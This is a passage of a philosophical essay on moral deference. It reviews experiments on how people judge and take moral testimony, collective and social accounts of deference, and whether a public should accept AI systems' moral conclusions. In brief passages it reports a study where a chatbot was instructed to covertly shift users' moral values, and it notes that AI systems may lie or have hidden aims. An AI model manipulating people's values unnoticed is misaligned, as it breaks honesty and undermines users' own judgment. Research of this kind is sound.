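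These results fit poorly with Hills's view that Eleanor can gain knowledge from her friend and lacks only understanding. Andow suggests that participants may not distinguish moral knowledge from moral understanding. Another possible explanation is that participants weren't told the friend was reliable. Most people would trust almost any friend to see whether a painting is large, but not to judge whether an action is immoral. Hills and Howell avoid this credentials problem by stipulating a reliable source, but Andow's participants may have been reacting partly to it.

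Andow also asked participants how often people disagree about such matters, and how often they lie or pretend to be good judges. Morality and size differed in how legitimate it seemed to rely on a friend, and perceived disagreement statistically accounted for about 36% of that gap. Perceived deception accounted for about 35%, but the two shares may overlap, so they can't be added. Neither accounted for a detectable share of the gap in knowledge ratings. These results give some support to Sliwa's appeal to controversy, but not as an explanation of the knowledge ratings, where morality and size differed most.

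Doubt about moral truth doesn't seem to explain the results either. Participants read about two men arguing over whether it is okay to hit people just because you feel like it. They tended to reject the idea that there is no fact of the matter, whereas participants who read an argument about whether the Empire State Building is large leaned slightly towards accepting that idea. But hitting people for no reason is an unusually clear case, and participants might have responded differently to a question about eating meat.

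Li (2022), in *Trust and Skepticism*, also used clear moral cases, testing 163 adults and 261 children aged four to six, from the United States and China. Some participants watched two speakers agree that, for example, it is bad to shove someone. One speaker said she knew this because she had thought about it, and the other said she knew because someone had told her. The remaining participants heard the same two reasons for a claim about what was inside a container, such as a sandwich in a paper bag. Li then asked which speaker had the better reason.

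American adults chose "someone told me" in 7% of the moral trials, compared with 74% of the factual ones. Chinese adults chose it in 24% of the moral trials and 58% of the factual ones. Adults' most common explanation in the moral trials was that people need to judge for themselves. Adults in both countries also showed less liking for the speaker who had relied on someone else when the question was moral than when it was factual.

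Controversy can't explain this, because hardly anyone disputes that shoving people is bad. Ignorance might, since an adult who knows only from someone else that shoving is bad seems to have the same problem as Sam. The comparison is also unfair, because people can work out whether shoving is wrong by thinking about it, which is a poor way to find out what is in a bag. One participant remarked that unless the speaker had "the power to investigate jars with her mind", she was just guessing. A fairer comparison would use a factual question that people can settle by thinking, such as a sum.

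The children did not distinguish between moral and factual knowledge in this way. American children chose "someone told me" in 45% of moral trials and 50% of factual ones, and Chinese children did so in 34% and 38%. Adults' tendency to look down on second-hand moral knowledge seems to develop after the age of six.

### Is Eleanor being true to herself?

In 2017 the philosopher Andreas Mogensen proposed that moral deference seems wrong because it conflicts with the ideal of authenticity, or being true to oneself. Some psychologists think people see a person's moral outlook as the core of who she is. If so, taking moral views from a friend might seem like giving up part of oneself in a way that asking a friend for directions does not. Mogensen doubts that the ideal of authenticity survives scrutiny, so he thinks his explanation helps the optimists.

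Shannon Brick tested this hypothesis in *Deference to Moral Testimony and (In)Authenticity*. In her first study, 451 people in the United States each read one of two stories about Eleanor. In both, a reliable friend tells Eleanor that eating meat is wrong, and she becomes a vegetarian. In one she simply believes her friend, while in the other she thinks the matter through and reaches the same conclusion.

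Participants rated how they felt about Eleanor on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 2.86 when she deferred and 3.60 when she thought for herself. They also rated whether she was being true to herself, with averages of 2.50 when she deferred and 3.82 when she thought for herself. Both differences are large by the usual standards of psychology. But 2.86 is very close to the neutral midpoint of 3, so on average participants neither approved nor disapproved of Eleanor when she deferred. She heard her friend's verdict in both versions, so participants rated her lower because she accepted it without thinking further, much as a moderate pessimist would expect.

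After Brick controlled for participants' own views about meat, the authenticity ratings statistically accounted for about three-quarters of the effect on feelings. This gives Mogensen less support than it seems to, because Brick varied what Eleanor did, not how authentic she seemed. Participants' feelings could have influenced their authenticity ratings, since people who already think badly of Eleanor may be more willing to say that she isn't being true to herself.

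Brick's second study, with about 900 people and scales from 1 to 7, added a non-moral question. In the new stories, Eleanor doesn't know how to cook meat well, and her friend recommends a searing pan. Participants felt less positive about Eleanor when she deferred on the ethics of meat (the average fell from 4.81 to 4.11), but deferring on cooking made no difference (4.94 either way). Deferring made her seem less authentic in both cases. Her average authenticity rating fell from 5.09 to 3.59 in the moral case, which is below the midpoint of 4, and from 5.60 to 4.85 in the cooking case.

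The wording of the stories may explain some of this. Only the story about moral deference says that Eleanor asked her friend "rather than thinking further"; the story about deferring on cooking says just that she talks to a friend and believes her. The extra phrase makes Eleanor sound lazy, which could lower readers' opinion of her whatever she asked about. Cooking also matters much less than whether eating meat is wrong. A better test would put the same phrase in both stories and use a more important factual question, such as which medical treatment to choose.

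Even a cleaner result wouldn't settle whether deference is wrong, because we still wouldn't know what people mean by being true to oneself or whether it matters. If they mean standing out from the crowd, Brick finds it hard to see why we should want people's moral beliefs to differ. If they suspect that Eleanor is posing, like Sliwa's teenager who wants to fit in with her friends, they have a good objection to posing, but not everyone who defers is posing.

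If they mean that her beliefs should express her own moral outlook, it depends on what that outlook is like. Peter often failed to notice sexism, so being truer to himself would hardly have helped him judge the men in his house better.

### What people do when they get moral advice

Brick's participants judged someone else's deference. Other experiments give people moral testimony and record whether they change their own judgment.

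In an earlier part of Li's project, 180 adults and 379 children aged three to five heard about characters who did something with an invented name, such as "mibbing", that made another child cry. An adult speaker then told some of them that mibbing was good, either because it got the mibber a new toy to play with or because "I get to decide". The adults weren't persuaded. The children rated mibbing as less bad than children who hadn't heard the speaker approve of it, both in their own judgments and when passing those judgments on to someone else, though on average they still considered it more bad than good. By age five, they were less impressed by "I get to decide".

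Adults can dismiss moral testimony that contradicts something obvious, but they are easier to persuade when they face a real dilemma. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, gave 189 people in the UK six everyday conflicts between self-interest and consideration for others. In one, someone agrees to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that they could get $300 for it online.

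After each dilemma, participants read four sentences of advice favouring either the selfish or the unselfish option. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, generated all of the advice, but some participants believed that it came from a man with a PhD in philosophy. Participants then marked what should be done on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the unselfish one.

Participants who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who read unselfish advice. Whether they thought the adviser was a human or a language model made no detectable difference, though they rated the human as more reliable (58 out of 100, against 51). They also rated the human as more trustworthy, but only when the advice was unselfish. Everyone in this study received advice, so it can't show how much the selfish or the unselfish advice changed people's answers compared with no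 advice.

Landes and colleagues fixed this in a second study by asking 490 people for their judgment both before and after the advice. In between, participants put their own questions to a GPT-4o chatbot called AdviceAI, which the researchers had instructed to be useless for some of them. When one participant asked how to deal with teammates who weren't doing their share, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants. Participants rated the quality of the useless version at −33 and the useful version at 38, on a scale from −50 to 50.

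All participants then saw sensible-sounding advice about a dilemma they had already judged. Selfish advice moved their answers an estimated 18 points towards the selfish option, whether AdviceAI had previously been useful or ridiculous. Unselfish advice moved them less, and again the chatbot's record made no significant difference.

This is odd behaviour for people relying on an adviser's judgment. Andy trusts a moral philosopher about euthanasia because she has been right before, and he would presumably stop if she started giving absurd advice. Landes's participants seem to have been responding to the advice itself. They might have found its reasons convincing, or accepted its recommendation because nothing looked wrong with it.

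### Do the reasons make a difference?

A third study tried to separate these possibilities. In it, 663 people judged a dilemma, used the useful version of AdviceAI, and then received selfish advice in one of three forms. Some read a recommendation with good reasons, for example that the extra $100 could pay for education and that the uncle would probably understand. Others read a bare recommendation followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma. The rest read a recommendation with absurd reasons, for example that laptops can become sentient and that fortune-telling squirrels favoured the higher price.

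The bare recommendation moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option. From the reported averages, the recommendation with good reasons moved them about 10 points, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant. The absurd reasons moved people about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to moral advice case by case, as long as it "seems good enough". They add that Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl independently found in 2026 that a short justification didn't make advice about a life-and-death dilemma more persuasive.

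The finding that good reasons persuaded people no more than no reasons did calls for some caution. The researchers chose a sample large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 9 points (a quarter of a standard deviation) in people's final answers, so they could easily have missed a real advantage of 3 points. The reasons were also fairly obvious. Someone who reads only "sell the laptop for more money" and a reminder of the $300 offer can see the main reason for herself. Good reasons might be more persuasive if they drew attention to something people had overlooked, as Julie's questions did for the man with the quarrelsome relative.

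These people may also not have deferred in the sense that worries philosophers. Landes and colleagues say people defer when they give testimony considerable weight as evidence. Lewis objects only to firm belief based on testimony, and a move of 7 points on a 100-point scale looks more like taking advice into account. But people made this shift without being given any reason, and Hills thinks they should not settle for that.

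### What people say and what they do

People said they didn't want moral advice from AI even when the technology was much weaker. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) showed 286 American adults pairs of short explanations of why an action was or wasn't wrong. The actions ranged from robbing someone at gunpoint to wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. A philosophy undergraduate had written one explanation in each pair, and GPT-4 had generated the other.

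Participants, who did not know that a computer was involved, tended to rate GPT-4's explanations as more intelligent, trustworthy and virtuous than the students', but not more compassionate. Yet when Aharoni and colleagues asked them how willing they would be to ask a chatbot for moral advice, their average answer was 2.38 on a scale from 1 to 5.

The students were not experts, and most of the actions were easy to judge. But Landes and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which people rated a language model's moral advice as more moral, thoughtful and correct than an expert's.

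In more recent studies, people show the same reluctance but are still influenced. According to the University of Kent's *People’s trust in AI systems to make moral decisions*, even people who agreed with an AI's moral decision expected to disagree with AI in future. In *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries, participants generally trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones but still tended to adjust their judgments towards the AI's advice. Wolff, in a dissertation reporting four studies, found no meaningful difference in how persuasive AI and human advisers were. In one of those studies, people often abandoned an earlier moral decision when the advice went against it.

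One explanation for this gap is that people asked whether to trust a chatbot about morality think about the chatbot, while people given a dilemma and a plausible suggestion think about the suggestion. They may not notice its effect on them. In Landes's third study, participants mostly said that the advice hadn't affected their answer, and they rejected the idea that the AI's recommendation was itself a reason to change it. Those who read good reasons said they had rethought their answers more than those who read none, but they didn't change them significantly more.

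This also helps explain how people can disapprove of Eleanor and still behave a little like her. Brick's story makes it explicit that Eleanor believed her friend instead of thinking further. People rarely see their own deference described so clearly. If they don't recognise it, disapproving of deference in others will do little to stop them from deferring.

The influence may also last. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated moral scenarios and then discussed some of them with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgments. The chatbot made them stricter about some scenarios and more lenient about others, and the shifts were larger two weeks later. A control chatbot had no such effect, but participants found the two equally likable and convincing and didn't realise that one was trying to persuade them. The sample is small, so the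 size of the effect is uncertain.

Conversations like these can change people's minds through good arguments, which no pessimist would object to. This may also have happened in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), in which a language model argued against people's answers to two dilemmas about killing one person to save several. When the killing meant switching a runaway trolley onto another track, 32% of participants reversed their judgment, and 37% did so when it meant pushing someone off a footbridge. These figures don't distinguish people who saw the force of the argument from those who simply gave way.

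Researchers could find out by testing the abilities on Hills's list. They could give some people a bare verdict, give others the reasons as well, and leave a third group to think without help. A few weeks later, they could ask everyone to explain the verdict and apply it to new cases, as Eleanor would have to do with leather and mussels. This would also test the claim, which several pessimists rely on and none of these experiments tested, that people who already have an answer stop looking for reasons.

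## What changes when a whole society defers?

If people stop looking for reasons once they have a moral answer, it matters how many stop at once. When only Eleanor takes her friend's word about meat, other people are still thinking about the question and may tell her if the friend is wrong. If everyone she knows takes the same friend's word, nobody around her is likely to notice a mistake. Even if the friend is right, only the friend can teach anyone the reasons.

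It could be that each person would do well to defer to the best available judge, but that everyone would do badly if they all did. So an argument that Eleanor did nothing wrong doesn't show that a whole society could defer as she did and be fine.

### One judgment repeated a thousand times

*An Epistemic Free-Riding Problem?* (List and Pettit, 2003) discusses a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet proved in the eighteenth century. Suppose the members of a group are each more likely than not to judge a yes-or-no question correctly, and their judgments are independent, so that one person's mistake doesn't make anyone else's more likely. Then the majority is more likely to be right than any single member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. List and Pettit compare the members to throws of a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Ten throws may well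 produce five or more tails, but a thousand throws will almost never produce 500 or more.

Imagine a thousand people, each with a 60% chance of being right about whether a war is just. If they judge independently, the chance that the majority fails to get the right answer is about one in ten billion. Now suppose one of them thinks about the war and the other 999 adopt her answer. All thousand agree, but they have the same 40% chance of being wrong as she does.

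Their agreement is also poor evidence for anyone else. Suppose an outsider starts with even odds. One person's judgment that the war is unjust raises the odds that it is unjust to 0.6/0.4, or 1.5 to 1. The 999 copies add nothing, because those people would have repeated whatever she said. If a thousand independent judges split 505 to 495 against the war, the outsider can cancel out 495 on each side and count the remaining ten, which gives odds of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. (Such a close split would be surprising from judges this good, so the outsider should also start to doubt the 60%.)

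This calculation is the same whether the single source is a priest, a newspaper or an AI system. A more reliable source would help. If it is right 90% of the time, so is everyone who defers to it, though they are all wrong in the same cases. It would take about forty independent judges, each right 60% of the time, to match that accuracy.

According to List and Pettit, people who learn about the theorem may be tempted to free-ride, copying the majority instead of judging for themselves. If enough of them do, the majority is no longer worth copying. But List and Pettit also describe a harmless kind of deference, in which everyone first states her own judgment truthfully and then votes with the majority. The unanimous vote is as reliable as the original majority, because each person's judgment counted before she deferred. Enoch's narrator could do something similar by saying openly that he first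 thought the war was justified, and then voting with Alon.

Real moral judgments don't fit the theorem's assumptions very well. People with the same upbringing share many errors, so a thousand neighbours may be worth only a few independent judges. The theorem also implies that independent judgment protects a society only if its members are already fairly good judges. If each person has only a 40% chance of being right, perhaps because they all grew up among slaveholders, the majority of a large group will almost certainly be wrong, and the group would do better to listen to one good reformer.

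### Every moral compass

Fileva thinks the unease about moral deference comes from a commitment to settle moral questions together. She rejects four explanations that concern only the person who defers, who supposedly lacks understanding, feeling, virtue or autonomy. Her main objection is that people who rely on their own intuitions may lack the same things, and hardly anyone minds.

Philosophers have struggled to explain why people judge different versions of the trolley dilemma differently, but most of them still trust their intuitions about it. Someone can judge a disaster in a distant country to be terrible without feeling distressed. A perfectly wise person wouldn't judge by gut feeling alone, but that doesn't make it inappropriate for the rest of us. A person who chooses an adviser decides what to rely on without weighing the reasons herself, and so does a person who trusts an intuition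 she can't explain. Fileva adds that relying on others for ordinary facts involves the same loss of independence, so autonomy can't explain why morality seems special.

Hazlett, in *Towards Social Accounts of Testimonial Asymmetries* (2017), gives an example of the same problem. A naive soldier believes that soldiers should always follow orders. Her commander orders her to take part in a massacre, and she is so repelled that she can't go through with it. She may now know that taking part would be wrong without understanding why, and it would be strange to tell her that she shouldn't believe it until she does.

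These examples count against the view that nobody should hold a moral belief without understanding it. They are less damaging to Howell and Fletcher, who can say that the soldier, unlike someone who has heard only a verdict, is reacting to the massacre itself. Fileva answers that people may rely on their own understanding or feelings but need a special reason to rely on someone else's. She then has to explain why it matters whose understanding or feelings people rely on.

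Her explanation is what she calls collective moral governance. In Western societies, at least, people expect every adult without a serious impairment to help work out what is right, much as they expect citizens to take part in politics. This is a duty as well as a right. Ideally the community consults "every moral compass", including intuitions that people can't support with arguments. That is why it sounds wrong to say "I believe the war is just because Beth told me that it is". By discouraging such answers, people push one another to keep using their moral judgment. Nobody expects the public to help find the truths of physics, so it is fine to leave physics to physicists.

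Fileva illustrates the duty with a scene from Shakespeare's *Henry V*. The king, in disguise, tells two of his soldiers that his cause is just. Williams replies that this is more than they know. Bates adds that they needn't find out, because if the cause is wrong, their obedience to the king clears them of blame. Neither man defers to the king's moral judgment, since neither forms a belief about the war. But Fileva thinks they fail in their duty to judge the war and object if they find it unjust. By her standard, people who avoid deferring by never making up their minds also fail in this duty.

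Collective governance doesn't explain every case in which relying on moral testimony seems strange. A man with amnesia who believes cruelty is wrong only because he reads it in his diary is relying on his own earlier moral judgment. The community hasn't lost anyone's judgment, yet his belief still seems strange. Fileva could say that we react to him out of habit, but accounts that focus on the individual explain his case more directly.

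Fileva also recognises that other communities divide moral work differently. Some religious believers look to a holy book or the Pope, and Plato wanted everyone to listen to philosophers. John Kekes, a contemporary defender of conservatism, thinks people can flourish while accepting moral authorities, just as they accept medical ones. Fileva needs more than a description of Western habits to show that collective governance is better.

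Part of Fileva's answer concerns dignity. A person born into a deferential society would face pressure to defer even when she could see the truth better than the authority. Fileva quotes Stevens, the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*, who trusted his misguided employer for years and regrets that he can't even say he made his own mistakes. The other part concerns error. An authority may be selfish, and even a wise one can't take in every relevant perspective. The argument from error is better because it applies even to people who would be happy to defer, and Condorcet's theorem supports it wherever people judge better than chance.

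### A society without iconoclasts

Hazlett also gives a social explanation for the oddity of deference, but he tries to cover beauty and religion as well as morality. He imagines a society whose members settle questions about the ethics of a war, the quality of a painting or the existence of God by asking someone who knows, as we might to find out who won the 1994 football World Cup.

This society would have no iconoclasts, because nobody would disagree with what they took to be the experts' shared view. In our society, someone can accept that art critics are experts, know that they admire the painter Cy Twombly, and still think his paintings are bad. Two friends who disagree about Twombly today might go to a museum and look again. In the deferential society, they would argue about which critics are the real experts, and a dispute about eating meat would become a dispute about Maggie's qualifications.

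Hazlett gives three reasons to think that a society whose members all deferred would lack something valuable. Open disagreement may help a society discover the truth. Collective decisions may be legitimate only if citizens have argued about them. And a society in which everyone holds the same moral, artistic and religious views may be worse because those views are part of what makes its members distinct people. Beliefs about who won the World Cup don't play this role, so no one misses diversity of opinion about them.

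A critic might point out that people could defer to different experts who disagree. Hazlett replies that these people would still have no reason to discuss the moral questions themselves. Choosing experts out of blind loyalty would be irrational, while choosing them by checking their records would require people to make some moral judgments of their own, so they would no longer be deferring about everything.

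A single act of deference does little of this damage. Hazlett compares it to dropping one piece of litter, which people still consider wrong although it barely affects the landscape. He also allows the usual exceptions for urgent decisions, such as a snap referendum, and for young children, who in his view aren't yet full members of the conversation.

Hazlett's account fits Andow's finding that people were even more reluctant to rely on a friend's word about beauty than about morality. It works less well for obvious moral truths. Nobody wants a wider range of opinions about torturing babies, but it still seems suspicious if Dave thinks it is wrong only because Dana says so. Hazlett can more plausibly appeal to the value of discussion than to the value of diversity here, since it may be good for people to talk about why torture is wrong even if none of them defends it.

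People can value discussion and still take one another's opinions into account. Fritz points out in *What Pessimism about Moral Deference Means for Disagreement* that someone who learns that another person disagrees can become less confident or suspend judgment without deferring. If most people responded to moral experts by becoming less confident, they would still have views of their own to discuss.

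### Dead dogma

Hazlett's first reason comes from John Stuart Mill, who argued in the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859) that people need to hear their opinions challenged, even the true ones. He wrote that without full and frequent discussion, a true opinion becomes "a dead dogma, not a living truth".

Mill thought that when a society defers, people first forget the grounds of an opinion and then much of its meaning, until they are repeating phrases that hardly affect how they live. His main example is Christians, who sincerely say they should also give their coat to someone who takes their cloak, but in practice follow the customs of their class and country. A belief held without grounds may also give way "before the slightest semblance of an argument". Mill made an exception for mathematics, where there is nothing to be said on the wrong side. In morality and politics, he thought, a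 person who can't answer the other side has no good ground for preferring her own.

The belief that slavery is wrong is a hard case for Mill's claim that unchallenged beliefs become dead dogma. Most people alive today first learned that slavery is wrong from parents or teachers. Few have met anyone who defends slavery, and few could answer a clever defence of it. Yet a slave market would horrify them, and argument is unlikely to change their minds. They accepted the conclusion on trust, but anyone who learns what slavery was like can quickly see much of what was wrong with it. Most would keep the belief even if their teachers retracted it, so they are no longer deferring.

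Mill's warning fits better when the reasons are harder to see. Suppose a man believes it is wrong to buy a kidney from a willing seller, only because everyone around him thinks so. The belief does him no evident harm and may protect poor people from exploitation. But an eloquent economist might quickly change his mind, whether or not she was right, because he has no reasons to weigh against her arguments. Even the belief that slavery is wrong may have lost part of its meaning for someone who condemns the slavery she saw in her schoolbooks but doesn't recognise forced labour in other forms.

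Mill thought human well-being could almost be measured by the number of important truths that nobody disputes any longer. He called the loss of discussion "no trifling drawback", but thought the benefit of general agreement outweighed it. He wanted teachers to find a substitute, such as the questioning in Plato's dialogues, that would make students feel the force of objections nobody around them still held. This is more practical than keeping every moral question open. For example, a society can teach children that slavery is wrong and later ask them to answer arguments for it.

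### Whose word do people take?

Mill worried about what happens to true opinions held on trust. When the opinions are false, it matters who started them. In an unequal society, those who seem most reliable may simply have the highest status, while people of lower status learn to doubt themselves.

Dular (2017), in *Moral Testimony under Oppression*, challenges optimists' usual defence of deference, that a person may defer when she is uncertain and believes someone else is more reliable. Dular argues that both the person's uncertainty and her judgment of who is reliable vary with social status and are products of oppression. She concludes that people in this position have a moral obligation *not* to defer, chiefly because deferring would help preserve the unjust hierarchy.

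For example, suppose a woman in Peter's housing cooperative noticed sexist behaviour, but Peter confidently told her it was nothing, and she believed him because men like him usually sounded more sure of themselves. She would meet both of the optimists' conditions, but the house would lose the judgment of someone who had seen the problem. If many women did the same, other residents might mistake their agreement for independent confirmation that Peter was right.

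Dular's conclusion seems too broad if it covers everyone who is uncertain and thinks someone else is more reliable. Susan, for instance, doubts her judgment about her friends' pranks because she is loyal to them, and she trusts an outsider because the outsider lacks that loyalty. Her deference need not depend on anyone's status. The argument is much more convincing as a warning to ask why one adviser seems more credible than another.

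In some cases the remedy may be more deference in the other direction, from people outside a marginalised group to its members. Pearlman and Williams argue in *Why You Ought to Defer* that when members of such a group testify about being marginalised, outsiders have a duty to believe them and act accordingly, unless other reasons outweigh that duty. Hazlett agrees that such deference can be good for a society, since it brings in views that too few people hold.

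One argument for this is that outsiders may not know what to look for. Chamberlain (2024), in *Moral testimony and epistemic privilege*, recalls teaching philosophy in an English prison, where a man remarked ruefully that nobody had offered him a boiled egg in several years. An outsider listing the hardships of prison would probably not have thought of that. But a person's experience of a practice gives her more authority about what it is like than about every moral question it raises. The prisoner knows more than most people about living without small choices, but he doesn't necessarily know more about how long sentences should be.

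### Dividing the moral work

Nobody has time to think carefully about every moral question, from kidney sales to the treatment of prisoners. A society whose members refused all deference would have many shallow opinions and find it hard to act together. Jones and Schroeter (2014), in *Co-deliberation, Joint Decision, and Testimony about Reasons*, say that a moral community has to work out what is valuable and coordinate its members' actions. Deliberating together serves both purposes, so their warning against refusing even limited deference applies to whole communities as well as to Peter's house.

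Condorcet's theorem is compatible with widespread deference. Suppose that in a town of 1,001 people, 101 think about a question independently, each with a 60% chance of being right, and the other 900 adopt the answer most of them reach. That answer has about a 98% chance of being right. If a different group takes on each new question, everyone eventually gets some practice at judging. A town where most people defer can still be reliable as long as enough people judge each question for themselves, their mistakes are fairly independent, and the rest can find out what they concluded.

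Moral progress seems to need such a division of labour too. Someone had to argue against slavery when most respectable people accepted it, but after abolition, generations of children learned that it was wrong before they could follow the arguments. If every reform had to wait until everyone understood the reasons for it, the victims would go on suffering in the meantime. So widespread deference can help spread and preserve a moral improvement.

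But it can't start one unless some people refuse to defer. Fileva notes that dissenters usually suffer for speaking up, so their dissent gives the rest of us some evidence that we may be doing something wrong. In Hazlett's deferential society, a person who began to suspect that the experts were wrong about slavery would drop the suspicion as soon as she checked what they thought. The 900 people in the town can safely leave a question to the other 101 only if they would still listen to a neighbour who said that all 101 had missed something.

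## What would a public gain and lack by accepting an AI's moral conclusions?

A town can leave a moral question to 101 of its people partly because anyone can ask them for their reasons. But an AI deliberation might reach a conclusion for reasons nobody in the town could follow.

Suppose a company plans to create digital minds, computer programs with experiences and interests of their own. Each would work cheerfully for an afternoon, then merge in the evening with a thousand others into one mind that remembers all their work. The minds wouldn't suffer or object to merging. Before the company goes ahead, thousands of AI systems deliberate for months and conclude that creating these minds would be wrong. Their reasoning fills millions of pages, and philosophers who try to read it soon get lost.

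Suppose also that everyone already knows the relevant non-moral facts, so that accepting the conclusion would be pure moral deference.

The idea of giving moral questions this much thought owes a lot to the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill. According to the EA Forum's *Long reflection*, they argued that once humanity is reasonably safe from extinction, it should spend a long time working out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible with the universe's resources. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects 2018 interviews in which MacAskill imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years. Aristotle was brilliant and morally committed but still defended slavery, so MacAskill thinks we are probably making mistakes just as bad.

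MacAskill thought it would be reckless to tell very capable AI systems to work out what is right and then do it. He preferred that the systems do moral philosophy and give people arguments, while people made the moral judgments themselves or gradually handed that task over to the systems.

Forethought, a group that studies rapid AI progress, recently suggested in *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* that reflection might take thousands of years if people insist on doing all of it themselves, or perhaps only months. Stefan Torges, writing for Forethought in November 2026, argues that months would be enough only if people handed almost all of the reflection to AI systems. A public that wants answers within months will have to accept some whose reasoning it hasn't followed.

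### Testimony or an instrument reading?

Philosophers usually define testimony as requiring an intention to communicate. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), a thesis from Virginia Tech, argues that present AI systems probably have no such intentions. If so, the verdict on merging minds may be more like a thermometer reading than a friend's remark. The philosopher Ori Freiman puts AI output somewhere between the two and calls it "quasi-testimony". In *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, Weng Hong (2026) considers this category unnecessary. The Virginia Tech thesis proposes treating AI systems as if they were human testifiers, without claiming that they are.

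Whether an AI is more like a speaker or an instrument could affect how much evidence the public needs before accepting its conclusions. Non-reductionists hold that a listener may believe a speaker unless there are grounds for doubt, but nobody should trust an unfamiliar instrument until someone has tested it. The distinction matters little for the question of merging minds, which is so new and difficult that people would have grounds to doubt even a human speaker's verdict.

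Accepting moral conclusions from an AI also affects who is responsible for them. Eleanor's friend vouches for what she tells Eleanor about meat, and Eleanor can blame her friend for being careless. A thermometer can't lie, though its maker can tamper with it. With AI systems, the public has to consider both tampering and lying, since the company that built a system may have influenced its answer and the system may have hidden aims of its own.

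The public would understand no more from a reading of an AI's internal states than from its bare assertion, since neither shows why, for example, merging minds is wrong. Relying on Howell's imaginary brain scanner caused the same unease as taking a friend's word.

Lu (2026) suggests in *Meta-ethics and AI* that today's "AI ethics" may be merely an extension of the designers' ethics. Designers choose the training data and reward the answers that human raters prefer, so people who follow a chatbot's moral advice may indirectly be taking its designers' word. This is plausible for a chatbot's quick answer, but less so for a long deliberation that reaches a conclusion none of the designers held.

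Lu would say that an AI system had its own ethics if it could derive moral principles, intend to act on them, and revise them when it found inconsistencies. Lu compares Deep Blue, which relied on rules that people had written for evaluating chess positions, with AlphaGo, which found Go strategies that professionals then studied and adopted. But people knew AlphaGo's strategies were good because it won, and a moral deliberation could be just as original and still be wrong.

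### Replacing one's reasons or adding to them

Nadia, a citizen who has thought about merging minds, sees nothing wrong with it. When she hears the AI's verdict, she could discard her own reasons and believe it, or weigh it along with them. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, calls the first policy AI preemptionism. It extends a view that Linda Zagzebski defends about human authorities.

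The main argument for replacing one's reasons is based on track records. Suppose the AI deliberation answers 95% of such questions correctly and Nadia 60%, and that their mistakes are independent. If she always adopts its verdict, she will also be right 95% of the time. If she sticks to her own view in a random tenth of their disagreements, her accuracy falls to 91.5%.

But someone who weighs reasons doesn't choose at random when to disagree with the AI. If Nadia starts from even odds, the AI's verdict makes the odds 19 to 1 that creating merging minds is wrong, and her own contrary judgment divides them by 1.5. She still concludes that it is wrong, with about 93% confidence instead of the 95% she would have had if she had discarded her own reasons.

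Weighing one's own opinion against the AI's matters more when many people do it. If the citizens who independently judged merging minds permissible outnumbered those who judged it wrong by eight, their opinions would outweigh the AI's, since the same margin gave odds of about 26 to 1 among Lewis's ten judges. In practice, citizens share many assumptions, and the AI systems have probably learned most of their reasons from human writing, so this calculation may count the same reasons twice. Still, if all citizens discarded their own reasons, nobody would notice a reason that the AI systems had missed.

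Lange thinks that discarding one's reasons is riskier with AI systems than with human experts. Any authority can overlook something a listener knows, but because an AI system is opaque and usually right, the listener may assume that it has already considered her reasons. Human experts give listeners some warning by hesitating or making visible errors of logic, and Lange thinks AI systems provide fewer such signs. Nadia would also have nothing to replace the reasons she gave up.

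Lange's rule is to defer to an AI system of proven reliability unless one of these conditions holds:

- The question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A human or AI authority of similar reliability disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system may well not have considered.

This is closer to replacement than it seems, since a user with none of these doubts simply defers. But the first condition clearly holds in the case of merging minds. Lange's most promising example is medical imaging, where clinical tests can show whether a system was right, but nobody has validated an AI system on the ethics of new kinds of minds. So Nadia should not simply defer. She can still give the verdict some weight, and how much depends on how reliable the deliberation is.

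### Testing a system that learned from us

If the deliberation is reliable and people have good reason to think so, they could learn from it that creating merging minds is wrong, just as Susan can learn from an outsider that her friends are bullying someone. Disagreement might be less of an obstacle than it was for Eleanor, because few people would have an informed opinion about merging minds. But if another company's AI systems deliberated and reached the opposite conclusion, the public would be like the man with the disputed Monet.

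Melanie could learn something about Maggie by testing her on 20 moral questions, but she would learn less by testing an AI system the same way. If the system's training rewarded answers that people agree with, it would probably score 19 or 20 whether it reasoned well or had only learned what people tend to say.

Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, criticise standard tests of language models for a similar reason. These tests score only the final moral verdict, and a model that gets the right answer for the wrong reasons is unreliable in new situations. Their own test scores the reasoning. The openly available models they tried were weakest at abductive reasoning, or looking for the best explanation. But people need standards they can apply to score reasoning, so such a test is least useful when nobody can follow the argument.

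A better test would use questions that most people once got wrong. In another article for Forethought, Owen Cotton-Barratt suggests taking a language model trained only on old texts and working out how to get it to rederive later ideas. Researchers could adapt this to ethics by training a model only on writing from before 1750 and seeing whether it came to condemn slavery after deliberating about it. They would also have to check what else it condemned, because its answer about slavery would be less impressive if it also rejected the theatre and lending money at interest.

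Even a good result would leave doubts, because the researchers would know which answers they wanted and could keep adjusting the method until they got them. It would also show only that the system could reach moral conclusions we have already reached, and its verdict on merging minds goes beyond those.

Having more AI systems take part reduces the risk of error less than it might seem. If the systems are copies of one model, running more of them can cancel out random slips but not an error that they all learned in training. If there is a 10% chance that the copies share a false assumption that leads them to the wrong answer, the risk of a wrong answer is at least 10%, however many take part. Systems from different companies would help to the extent that their errors differed, but companies train their models on much of the same human writing.

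### Why a proof checker wouldn't settle it

People already accept mathematics they can't follow, including proofs that AI systems found. Someone can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program then checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. A person who trusts the checker doesn't have to trust whoever found the proof. She only has to make sure the formal statement is the theorem she had in mind.

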